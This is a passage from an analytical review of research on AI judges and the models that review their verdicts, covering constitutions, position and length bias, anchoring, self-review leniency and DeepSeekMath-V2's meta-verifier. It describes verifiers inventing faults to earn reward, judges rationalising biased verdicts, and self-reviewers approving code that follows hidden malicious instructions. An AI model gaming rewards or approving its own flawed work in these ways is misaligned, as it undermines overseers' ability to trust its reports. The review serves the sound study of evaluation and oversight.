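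The closest evidence concerns judges that apply detailed rules directly. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, wrote a separate "constitution" for each category of harmful content. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines, including required elements, decision logic, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. For each category, the judge labels harmful intent and harmful content separately. If a user asks a chatbot to write a defamatory message about a colleague and the chatbot refuses, the conversation contains harmful intent but no harmful content.

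Berlin and Swanda of Cisco had several models label real ChatGPT conversations, first with a one-paragraph definition and then with the full constitution, and counted how often each model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6. Disagreement fell for every model and label tested, but by very different amounts. The headline 57-fold reduction is for GPT-5.4 Mini labeling intent to harass, where disagreements fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro labeling hateful content, they fell only from 2.5 to 1.7.

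Part of the reduction may come from narrower definitions. Berlin and Swanda attribute the reduction to explicit exclusions, such as those for fiction without a real target or insults aimed at the AI. Exclusions leave fewer conversations to flag, and two models that each flag one conversation in 1,000 can disagree on at most two in 1,000, however differently they apply the rule. Under the constitution, the sample contained as few as 16 conversations with harassment.

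The constitutions also helped models more than people. On a benchmark of harmful requests, three human annotators with the full text disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 labels for nonviolent crime, compared with 84 for three models. The annotators tended to file a conversation under one category when several applied, and to react to a death threat even if it had no identifiable target. Smaller models made a similar mistake. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, GPT-5.4 Nano had flagged too much, usually because it matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exclusion that followed.

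### Agreement on a rule is not correctness

Neither more judges nor a reviewer that applies the same written rule will find a mistake in the rule itself. Suppose a workplace policy counts a message as harassment only if it names its target, and somebody writes to the whole office that the new receptionist on the third floor "will get what's coming to her". Three models classify the message as not harassment because it contains no name, and a constitutional reviewer confirms the verdict against the same clause. Every model has applied the policy correctly, but the policy wrongly excludes a threat against the receptionist.

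Models can also agree on a wrong reading of a good rule. A developer can't tell these cases from correct verdicts by agreement rates alone, and so still needs trusted labels. Berlin and Swanda report that a series of revisions to the harassment constitution raised F1 from 0.47 to 0.65, a real improvement but far less impressive than the 57-fold reduction in disagreement.

Berlin and Swanda use disagreement between models from different companies to find gaps in the constitution, rather than treating agreement as the final test. A human then approves a ruling that closes each gap. In most of the remaining disagreements they inspected, two models cited different provisions of the same document. The method depends on models disagreeing wherever the rule is unclear. The missing citation in the Thai bar exam is such a gap, but Claude, Gemini and GPT models gave the affected answers similar marks,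 so a search for disagreement could easily have missed it. An examiner with a different view of the law exposed the gap.

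## Whether reviewers inherit the judge's biases

Models that read a written rule the same way may also share biases unrelated to the rule, such as a preference for longer answers or for whichever answer comes first. A reviewer that shares the judge's bias will tend to approve the errors that bias causes, and even one that doesn't share it can repeat those errors if it follows the judge's verdict instead of the evidence.

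### Changing what shouldn't matter

Researchers can test a judge for bias without knowing which verdicts are right. The judge compares two answers, then compares them again after the researchers change something that should not affect the verdict. For example, a judge that favors whichever answer comes first will change its verdict when the answers swap places. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same.

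Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, ran this perturbation test on single judges and on two arrangements with several models. They made four changes, one at a time:

- They swapped the order of the answers (position bias).
- They made the second answer longer without improving it (verbosity bias).
- They added a statement that most people prefer one of the answers (bandwagon bias).
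- They told the judge to reason through the question before looking at the answers (chain-of-thought bias).

The last change, reasoning before giving a verdict, is a doubtful test of bias because it is supposed to change some verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues tested a GPT-4 judge on maths questions, reasoning first more than halved its errors.

The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They compared 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 439 pairs from CALM-Alignment, which has a human preference for each pair.

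### Debate and meta-judging under the test

The debate arrangement works much like DEBATE, with three rounds between a judge and a critic, but the critic also gives its own verdict, which the prompt encourages to differ from the judge's. In the meta-judge arrangement, two to four models judge independently and another model reads their judgments, then either picks the best one ("Select" mode) or writes its own ("Conclude" mode).

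The table shows the average change in consistency, in percentage points, compared with a single judge. The figures are the midpoints of the paper's confidence intervals.

| What changed in the prompt | One round of debate | Meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Order of answers | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| Length of one answer | −8.4 | −1.1 |
| Stated majority opinion | −4.4 | −2.6 |
| Reasoning first | −11.1 | −2.0 |

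Debate lowered consistency for every pairing of judge and critic, on both benchmarks and for all four changes. The size of the drop depended heavily on the critic. When the order of the answers changed, the Qwen judge working alone kept 77% of its MT-Bench verdicts. It kept 75% after one round of debate with Llama as critic and 59% after one round with DeepSeek-V3. Further rounds made little difference.

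Some of this drop may be noise rather than bias. A debate has more steps than a single judgment, so it has more chances to end differently even when the prompt stays the same. The consistency rate alone can't separate noise from bias, but running each debate twice on identical prompts would show how much of the inconsistency is noise.

The meta-judge was much more consistent than debate, but still 1.4 points less consistent on average than the same model judging alone. Ma and colleagues write in their introduction that Conclude mode reduces bias more substantially, but their own comparison of the modes found a difference of only 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

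Pools of two judges did worst, scoring about 1.9 points below a single judge, while pools of three and four did not differ significantly from a single judge. The makeup of the pools may explain this more than their size. The Qwen model was in every pool, and on its own it was the least consistent of the four judges when the order changed. Its share of the judgments fell from half in a pool of two to a quarter in a pool of four.

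The paper's most favorable example is GPT-4o-mini in Conclude mode with all four judges. On CALM-Alignment, its consistency when the order of the answers changed rose from 0.793 to 0.854, or about 27 more stable verdicts out of 439, but its consistency when one answer was padded fell from 0.789 to 0.768. Across all three meta-judges and both benchmarks, Conclude mode with four judges improved order consistency by an average of 2.7 points. That result was barely significant (p = 0.046) and was one of 24 such tests, so it could easily be luck.

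These experiments also can't show whether the meta-judge inherited a bias from the judges, because it saw the altered prompt too and might have reacted to the change by itself. A further test with PINE, a method that removes position bias by changing how a model processes the order of its input, is more informative. When Ma and colleagues added a PINE model to the pool of judges, the meta-judge's consistency hardly improved. In Select mode it chose the PINE model's judgment less often than random selection would have. The meta-judge evidently didn't recognise the one judgment that was free of position bias, and the researchers suspect that it favored compelling explanations instead. (The PINE model was also older than the others, so its judgments may have been worse in other ways.)

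PINE helped more as a critic. After three rounds of debate with it, GPT-4o-mini's order consistency on MT-Bench was 83.1%, compared with 79.3% alone. But Llama's order consistency on CALM-Alignment was 78.8%, still below the 82.3% it had without debate.

### How consistency relates to accuracy

If swapping two answers changes the verdict, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, because the better answer is the same in both orders. For a consistency rate *c*, average accuracy over the two orders can therefore be no higher than

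(1 + *c*) / 2

In the GPT-4o-mini example, this ceiling rose from 89.7% to 92.7%. But a high consistency rate doesn't guarantee any accuracy, because a judge that always prefers the answer with more commas passes the order test perfectly.

A less consistent arrangement can also be more accurate. The devil's advocate in DEBATE brought scores closer to human ratings, although the debates that Ma and colleagues ran made verdicts less stable. These results are compatible because a critic that changes many verdicts may fix more errors than it introduces. The human preferences in CALM-Alignment would have allowed a direct check of accuracy, but the paper's main results are all consistency rates.

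### Reasons that change with the label

*Faithful or Fabricated?* extends the perturbation test to the judge's reasons. Five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of a document. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both as paraphrases of each other, so neither was really better. The researchers changed only the labels that told the judge where each summary came from:

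- **Blind**: no labels.
- **Truth**: one summary labelled as a language model's work and the other as that of an older summarising program.
- **Flip**: the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo**: a credible-looking badge that contains no useful information.
- **Reveal-After**: the swapped labels first, then the original ones, after which the judge could revise its verdict.

For verdicts, the researchers measured what share of the shift from the Blind results was towards the summary the label favored. For explanations, they used only cases where the verdict stayed the same. They measured how much the explanation changed and how often its wording was closer to a description of the favored label than to a description of the other label.

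The evidence on verdicts is mixed. With the original labels, all of each judge's changed verdicts moved towards the summary the label favored, but with swapped labels almost none did. A judge that simply followed labels would have followed the swapped ones too. The measure also ignores how many verdicts changed, so a judge that changed two verdicts in 1,000 would get the maximum score if both moved towards the summary the label favored.

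The explanations changed a lot even when the verdict did not. The reported distance is 0.75 to 0.81, where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite. That is implausibly large for two texts about the same summaries, so the figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the paper also defines. The wording matched the favored label in about 43% of cases for Mistral 7B, 25% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, and at most 10% for the other three. The labels therefore seem to have changed the judges' explanations, but usually not in the label's favor.

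A separate test gives clearer evidence of rationalisation. The researchers padded one summary with redundant text to see whether judges would reward the length and then describe it as detail. The padding raised that summary's share of verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points, and 30% to 55% of explanations used language that matched the padding. Telling judges to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made both effects larger. So a rubric doesn't necessarily make a judge's reasons more trustworthy, and may just give it more ways to justify a preference.

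The paper's remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, splits the judgment into three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, but gives no scores or verdict.
2. It scores each summary using only those notes, which it may no longer change.
3. The scores are added up to produce the verdict.

With this procedure, padding changed at most 2% of verdicts. In the Reveal-After test, judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% with the ordinary prompt. The second range may partly reflect being asked to reconsider, since no condition asked judges to reconsider while keeping the labels the same.

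Proof-Before-Preference also made judges declare far more ties. That was correct for paraphrases, but the main tests don't show whether judges using the procedure still recognise when one summary is better. The judges could see the labels while writing their notes, so the notes may have been biased. The paper reports no confidence intervals and covers only summarisation, so its exact figures may not carry over to larger judges or other tasks.

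A reviewer that relies on the judge's rationale will find padding harder to catch than an arithmetic error. Suppose a judge prefers a padded summary because it "covers the topic in more detail". That reason is consistent, and a verdict-only reviewer can't see that the extra sentences repeat earlier ones. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) proposes measuring how often a judge's stated reason acknowledges a cue that could bias it, alongside how often swapping the cue changes the verdict. If a judge's verdicts follow the cue but its reasons rarely mention it, reading the reasons won't expose the bias, but running the judge again without the cue might.

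Accurate quotations don't solve this either. In *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues studied a pipeline that looks for illicit cryptocurrency transactions and cites regulations to justify its verdicts. In some test cases, they kept the facts but replaced the relevant regulations with ones that didn't apply. The pipeline's usual judge, Llama 3.1 8B, still flagged 90% of the violations. Of 123 flags it raised under the wrong regulations, 50 quoted one of those regulations word for word, and every quotation passed the pipeline's text-matching check. A constitutional reviewer would have to check both that the quoted clause exists and that it fits the facts.

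### Anchoring on a first verdict

Most second-level reviewers see the judge's verdict from the start. Silva and colleagues list it as part of the meta-judge's normal input. The verdict may then act as an anchor, a value that pulls later estimates towards itself even when it is uninformative.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by having them score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a supposed prior score, which was a random number below 4. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect.

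The value of the prior score did not always matter. On one text, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.0 without the added information to about 4.4 with it, and the probabilities for the first digit of its score hardly varied between prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9. GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted more to an earlier rejection than to the particular score, but on another text it gave higher scores when the prior score was higher. The attempt number may also have contributed, because the experiment didn't test the prior score separately.

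The experiment most relevant to reviewers used 441 messages from a compliance system, each of which a human had labelled with one of three categories. An older classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly and 219 correctly. GPT-4.1 labelled them again, either without seeing a previous label or after seeing a wrong one. The wrong label was the classifier's own mistake for the 222 messages, and one the researchers had assigned at random for the other 219.

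| Messages | GPT-4.1 right, blind | GPT-4.1 right, wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier was wrong (222) | 48 (21.6%) | 25 (11.3%) |
| Classifier was right (219) | 167 (76.3%) | 150 (68.5%) |

Seeing the judge's wrong label nearly halved the number of corrections GPT-4.1 made. But this doesn't show that blind review is more accurate overall, because GPT-4.1 saw only wrong labels. A real reviewer would also see right ones, and anchoring on those would prevent false alarms.

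Blind GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the classifier's wrong labels but changed 52 right ones to wrong, so it was right on 215 messages, four fewer than the classifier. A reviewer that saw every label would correct only 25, but it would still beat blind review if it changed fewer than 29 of the classifier's 219 right labels to wrong, and it would beat the classifier too if it changed fewer than 25. The experiment doesn't show how many it would change.

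Warning the reviewer has mixed results. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier label, its accuracy on the second group was 74.4% whether or not it saw a wrong label. On the first group, a visible wrong label still reduced corrections from 29.7% to 22.5%, and in a test with numerical scores the warning didn't reduce the shift. Shah and colleagues think their warning about the incomplete register made most judges switch from trusting the register to trusting the documents, rather than weighing the two case by case. A reviewer that reacted this way would avoid the harm of wrong verdicts but also lose the benefit of right ones.

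Other material in the prompt can have similar effects. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025) estimated how much each review of a scientific paper influenced the overall recommendation. The first review had a weight of 0.255 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.193 for human committees, though the sample was only 50 papers. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment with 12 models in which positive or negative earlier turns in a conversation shifted later judgments of the same item, mostly when the model was uncertain. A developer should therefore shuffle the verdicts that a reviewer reads together and start a new conversation for each case.

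### Leniency towards one's own output

A new conversation matters even more when a model reviews its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions. The models rated actions either in the conversation where they had produced them or in a new one, where the actions were presented as material from the user.

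In one test on software patches, a model's ratings separated working from failing patches almost perfectly when made in a new conversation, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own patch in the next turn, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply, mainly because models rated failing patches too highly. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. More reasoning didn't consistently help.

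Just telling a model that it had written the code changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared mostly when the conversation itself implied that the model was the author, and it was strongest when the model had produced the action. When another model had written the patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in every format, so a developer who tested a reviewer only on a fixed set of examples would overestimate how well it reviews its own output.

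These experiments concern actions rather than verdicts, but a judge asked "are you sure?" in the same conversation is in the same situation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found that models became more confident in an answer after choosing it, yet gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, 2025). A judge may therefore defend a wrong verdict when reviewing itself, but abandon a correct one when given an opposing view.

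A model that reviews its own answer in a fresh context is not told that it wrote the answer, but it still has the same blind spots. Those blind spots probably explain why the models in *Verification Mirage* were lenient towards their own wrong answers even when the answers were not labelled as theirs.

### Blind and informed review

A reviewer can avoid anchoring by judging the case before it receives the judge's verdict, but this can be harder than it sounds. In the cryptocurrency pipeline, for example, the judge is given a risk score from an earlier model, which plays much the same role as a first verdict. Chaughule and colleagues changed only this score, from 0.10 to 0.90, and counted how often the judge's verdict changed.

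On cases with readable facts, Llama 3.1 8B followed the score 96% of the time and the larger Llama 3.1 70B 15% of the time. On real Bitcoin transactions, which the judge saw only as anonymous numerical features, all four models tested followed it every time. The prompt told the models to match their verdict to the score, which partly explains these results. With a neutral prompt, three of the four followed it at most 10% of the time on the readable cases, and Llama 3.1 8B followed it 48% of the time. A reviewer thus seems most likely to defer to a first verdict when it can't interpret the evidence, which is also when its approval is least useful.

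The researchers then hid the score from the judge. Llama 3.1 8B flagged every transaction, legal or not, so its earlier verdicts had come from the score. Qwen2.5 14B was more selective, but it still flagged legal transactions with high hidden scores about twice as often as those with low ones. The score had leaked through the evidence, which another model had gathered while it could see the score. That model's behavior, such as the number of wallets it looked up, was enough to predict whether the score was high or low. Similarly, a reviewer that works from the judge's notes or selected quotations isn't blind to the verdict, even if the developer deletes it.

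Blind review also has drawbacks. A reviewer that never reads the rationale can't catch the false sum in the bookstore example unless it solves the problem correctly itself. One solution is to have the reviewer record a verdict from the raw evidence before reading the judge's verdict and reasons. The developer should keep the first verdict on record, since the Reveal-After results suggest that a model may readily change it. No published experiment seems to compare this procedure with informed review on the same mix of right and wrong verdicts.

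If a human settles every disagreement between the blind reviewer and the judge, the human's workload can grow quickly. In the cryptocurrency pipeline, where a disagreement between the blind judge and a separate rule sends a case to a human, the share of legal transactions needing review rose from 57% to 73% with Qwen2.5 14B. All eight illegal transactions in the sample reached a human, up from 45%, but with Llama 3.1 8B every legal one did too.

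## Reviewers trained to check a verifier's findings

Most of the reviewers discussed so far were general-purpose models that followed a prompt. Researchers have also trained models specifically to review verdicts, usually to help train a better judge that developers can then run without the reviewer.

### One model in three roles

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, researchers trained Llama 3 8B on data it produced in three roles. As an actor, it wrote seven answers to each prompt. As a judge, it scored each answer eleven times on a five-point scale, and the average scores determined which answers it was trained to prefer. As a meta-judge, it compared pairs of judgments of the answer whose scores varied most, given the question, the answer and the scoring rubric. The researchers used these comparisons to rank the judgments and trained the model to prefer the best one to the worst.

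They tested the model on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Over four rounds of training, the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Without the meta-judge, it reached 35.5%. But the researchers used the meta-judge only in the first two rounds, and the gap after the third was just 0.6 points. Most of the difference appeared in the fourth round. This may be a delayed benefit of a better judge, but the two versions also used different settings for favoring short answers.

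The meta-judge grew more biased with training, which limited how long it could be used. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The judge's agreement with human rankings increased from 62.8% to 66.6% after two rounds, then fell to 63.0% after four.

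Other researchers also trained judges on pairs of judgments. In Self-Rationalization, which Silva and colleagues describe in their survey, a model writes several judgments of the same answer and learns to prefer the better ones. The better judgments can be identified using correct labels, a meta-judge or a majority vote.

### A right score for an invented fault

The meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding had no outside standard to keep it from drifting. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started from expert labels instead. They trained a verifier to judge mathematical proofs and a meta-verifier to review the verifier.

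The team collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap gets 0. The verifier reads the problem and the proof, lists any faults it finds, and gives a score. Its initial reward was R_format × R_score. The first term is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise, and the second is

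R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the experts' score.

This reward does not depend on the faults the verifier reports, so a verifier can correctly guess that a proof deserves 0.5, invent a fault to match, and still earn the full reward. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses and trained the meta-verifier to predict the ratings. The meta-verifier does full-record review, since it reads the problem, the proof and the analysis. It checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score.

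An analysis gets 0 if all its reported faults are invented and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, or it reports none, it gets 1, with a reduction to 0.5 for inaccurate wording or a score that doesn't fit the faults. The researchers then continued training the verifier with the combined reward

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating.

Suppose the problem is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. A proof correctly factorises the expression into (n − 1)n(n + 1) and explains why one of three consecutive numbers is divisible by 3. It then states that the product is even without giving a reason, so the experts give it 0.5. The table shows the rewards for four possible analyses, assuming the layout is correct and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

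| The verifier's analysis | s′ | R_score | R_meta | R_V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the missing reason | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claims that the factorisation is wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports both | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports no faults | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The original reward is the same for the first two analyses, but the combined reward for the second is zero. The last analysis misses the only fault in the proof, yet still gets full marks from the meta-verifier. It loses reward only because the score it gives the proof differs from the experts' score.

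### What rose from 0.85 to 0.96

After training with the combined reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on validation data rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, whose ratings had also served as the reward in training. Some of the gain could therefore come from analyses that the meta-verifier rates higher but that are no more truthful. Ratings by mathematicians before and after this training would help settle this, but Shao and colleagues don't report any.

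The average also doesn't show how many analyses contained invented faults. The share of flawed analyses fell from 15% to 4% if each one got 0, or from 30% to 8% if each got 0.5. A verifier could also raise its average by reporting only the fault it is surest of, because leaving out a second fault carries no penalty as long as the score is right and fits the reported fault.

Someone who uses only the proof scores gains nothing from this improvement. It matters more when a person or another model acts on the reported faults. Shao and colleagues trained a proof-writing model that also assesses its own proofs, with a reward of

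0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (R_score × R_meta)

for output in the required format. A model that writes a worthless proof but accurately explains what is wrong with it earns 0.24, compared with nothing if it claims that the proof is perfect. The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also ran 64 verifications on each candidate proof, and the paper doesn't test the system without meta-verification, so the reviewer's contribution to that result is unknown.

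### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the proof-writing model improves, its errors become subtler and experts need more time to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports faults *m* times. The analysis counts as confirmed if a majority of the checks support it.
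3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis has a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

Suppose *n* = 8, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2. If three analyses give a proof 0 and the checks confirm two of them, the proof gets 0. If only one analysis reports a fault and one of its five checks supports it, the proof gets 1. If four of the five checks support it, the analysis is confirmed, but two confirmed analyses are needed, so the proof gets no automatic label.

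The checks make sound proofs less likely to get a wrong label. Suppose each of eight analyses of a sound proof has a 10% chance of inventing a fault, always with the same score. Without checks, at least two analyses would invent a fault 19% of the time, and the proof would get a wrong label. If a single check wrongly supports an invented fault 20% of the time, a majority of five checks does so about 6% of the time, and the risk of a wrong label falls to about 0.1%. These numbers assume independent errors, which is optimistic for repeated runs of the same model.

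For flawed proofs, the number of analyses matters more. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a subtle fault, and the checks always confirm it, the proof gets the right label about half the time, no label about a third of the time, and a wrong label of 1 about a sixth of the time. With 64 analyses, it would almost never get the wrong label. But if the verifier can't recognise that type of fault, the proof gets a 1 however many analyses the verifier runs, and the wrong label enters the training data for the next verifier.

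This procedure fully replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with expert judgments in quality checks but give no figure.

### Checking a fault and finding one

Shao and colleagues argue that automation is feasible partly because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. This seems plausible. If an analysis reports that step 4 divides by x − 1 without excluding x = 1, the reviewer only has to read step 4 and see whether anything earlier rules out that value. A verifier with no reported fault to check has to examine every step for errors and look for omitted cases. However, the paper presents the claim as something the team noticed during annotation and doesn't measure the difference.

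The advantage disappears for faults that the verifier never reported. To confirm that an analysis missed nothing, a reviewer has to search the whole proof, which was the verifier's task. Under DeepSeek's prompt, if the verifier found no faults, the meta-verifier must accept that finding as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. A meta-verifier that follows the prompt therefore catches none of the wrongly accepted proofs. Under the critique prompt in *ScalePRM* (2025), the reviewer must judge whether the verifier missed errors, but can do so only by verifying the solution again.

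Recent models accept many invalid proofs, and a reviewer that checks only the faults a verifier reports can't catch these errors. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, had experts annotate 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems and then tested models as verifiers. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones. Intern-S2-Preview, a 35-billion-parameter model, rejected 17 valid proofs and accepted 251 invalid ones. The reviewer could at best correct the wrong rejections, which make up 46% of GPT-5.5's errors and 6% of Intern-S2-Preview's.

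Even those corrections might be difficult. In 94 of its 95 wrong rejections, GPT-5.5 was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Such an omission may really be there, so a reviewer that only confirmed that it exists would uphold the wrong verdict. The reviewer would also have to judge how serious the omission is.

### Comparing findings with expert annotations

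Kong and colleagues also use a meta-verifier, but theirs compares a verifier's findings with expert annotations. For each invalid proof, the experts identified the first fatal error and any minor errors before it, and explained what was wrong. The meta-verifier, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is instructed not to regrade the proof itself. It gives a score of 1 for a full match, 0.75 if the verifier found the fatal error but missed minor ones or added a few false ones, 0.5 for a weak match, and 0 for the wrong verdict.

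The meta-verifier agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. When the same model verified proofs without the experts' annotations, it accepted 61% of the invalid ones. Comparing a list of findings with an expert's is evidently much easier than producing a good list.

This design also penalises missed faults. One proof in the benchmark tries to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. It never proves that a shortest curve exists, which is a fatal error, and it also contains a minor sign error. The table applies both papers' rules to four possible analyses of this proof, assuming that DeepSeek's experts would have given it 0.

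| The verifier's analysis | DeepSeek: R_meta | DeepSeek: R_V | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors, score 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the fatal error, score 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Only the sign error, score 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No errors, score 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek's meta-verifier gives all four analyses the same rating because none of them reports a fault that isn't there. The stricter design needs an expert annotation for every proof, so it can test or train a verifier but can't review the verdict on a new proof.

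Across eleven models, the average score on invalid proofs is 12.3 points lower when credit depends on the findings as well as the verdict. GPT-5.5's score drops from 73.3 to 55.1, evidently because some of its correct rejections cited the wrong faults or left some out.

Kong and colleagues also used the meta-verifier's ratings to train a verifier, and compared it with one rewarded only for correct verdicts. They scored each by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid and on invalid proofs. Rewarding the findings raised this score from 66.4 to 69.0, so better reasons came with slightly better verdicts, unlike at DeepSeek. But the test had only 94 proofs, so a difference this small could be due to chance. They later added repaired proofs to the training data as examples of valid ones, which raised the score by almost 13 points.

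### From proofs to open-ended grading

Proofs suit this kind of review because a reported fault usually either exists or doesn't, and the scoring rules connect faults to scores. When a judge prefers one letter of condolence because the other is "too formal", a reviewer can't check that reason in the same way. Even in mathematics, the seriousness of a fault can be hard to assess. In the Thai bar-exam study, trained examiners disagreed by several marks about a single missing citation.

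*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models rarely reached a right answer in mathematics by invalid reasoning. In open-ended comparisons of two answers, however, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. With only two options, a judge can easily be right for the wrong reason. In one example, a judge correctly preferred one of two answers about the French Revolution, but it praised that answer's structure and described both as factually correct. The human critic had found historical errors in the other answer. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because they depend on how closely the judge's critique matches a human's, and a judge can have a good reason that the human didn't mention.

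The researchers then tested whether models could recognise flawed critiques, using 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. Each reviewer either assessed a critique directly or compared its main points with those of a human critique. The table shows how many of the 49 each reviewer classified correctly.

| Reviewer | Direct assessment | Comparison with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 45 |
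| GPT-5 mini | 24 | 42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 | 36 |

The sample is small, but the differences are large. Two of the three models did no better than chance at checking a critique without a reference. None of the three was specially trained for the task, so a trained reviewer might do better.

Wang and colleagues did train one, which they call MetaRM. It learns from examples with human critiques to predict how a new critique would score, and then supplies rewards for examples that have no human critique. Adding this reward raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter judge on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the second figure, but its seven scores average 63.4%.)

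MetaRM's accuracy gradually fell when it was trained once and then left unchanged, because the judge's critiques changed as the judge's own training continued. Updating MetaRM alongside the judge prevented the decline. The same problem may affect DeepSeek's figure of 0.96, since DeepSeek first trained its meta-verifier on an earlier verifier's analyses. A developer who trains a reviewer on one version of a judge should retest the reviewer whenever the judge changes.

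For some tasks outside mathematics, a simple rule can replace the reviewer. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers to decide whether an image matches a description and, if it doesn't, to draw a box around the error. The reward for the box is its overlap with an annotated box, divided by the total area the two cover. Verifiers trained this way were about as accurate as verifiers that explained the error in words and were trained with a language model comparing their explanations with a reference (66.1% and 66.2% for one model, 67.1% and 67.0% for another). The rule is also much faster, and a verifier can't get a higher reward through persuasive wording.

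Zhang and colleagues also point out a drawback of DeepSeek's approach of multiplying rewards. A verifier that gives the wrong verdict gets no reward for its explanation, so a weak verifier gets little training in locating errors. Training the two skills as separate tasks improved accuracy by another 0.7 to 0.9 points. Wang and colleagues, however, found that rewarding good critiques attached to wrong verdicts made their judge slightly worse. The separate task in the image experiment avoids that problem because it never rewards a wrong verdict.

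*CAPE* (2025) makes the most direct claim of success beyond proofs. It multiplies the same three rewards and also has a meta-verifier discard individual issues it judges unconvincing. The paper reports that verifiers invented issues 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% with it. The strength of this evidence depends on whether people or the meta-verifier decided which issues were invented.

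## Second-level review compared with repeated judging and panels

Every reviewer adds at least one model call. A developer could instead use that call to run the same judge again, or to run a second judge that isn't shown the first verdict. Neither option needs training or a special prompt, so a reviewer is worth adding only if it outperforms both of these options and a single judge call.

### Which errors more votes can remove

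Suppose a judge gives verdicts on 100 items. On 80 of them it is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are random. On the other 20 it misunderstands something, perhaps a clause in the rubric, and is right only 10% of the time. With one call per item, the judge will on average get 72 of the first group and 2 of the second right, for an accuracy of 74%.

Now let the judge vote several times on each item, and let P be the probability that the majority matches the verdict it usually gives on that item. Then

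accuracy = 0.8P + 0.2(1 − P) = 0.2 + 0.6P

With five votes, P is 99.1% and accuracy rises to about 79.5%. P can't exceed 1, so accuracy can't exceed 80% however many votes are taken. On the 20 hard items, voting lowers accuracy, because the majority overrides the occasional verdict that is correct by luck.

More votes can even lower overall accuracy. The last column of this table changes only the judge's assumed accuracy on the hard items, to 40%.

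| Votes per item | Accuracy if right 10% of the time on hard items | Accuracy if right 40% of the time on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 85.7% |
| 11 | 80.0% | 84.9% |
| 51 | 80.0% | 81.5% |

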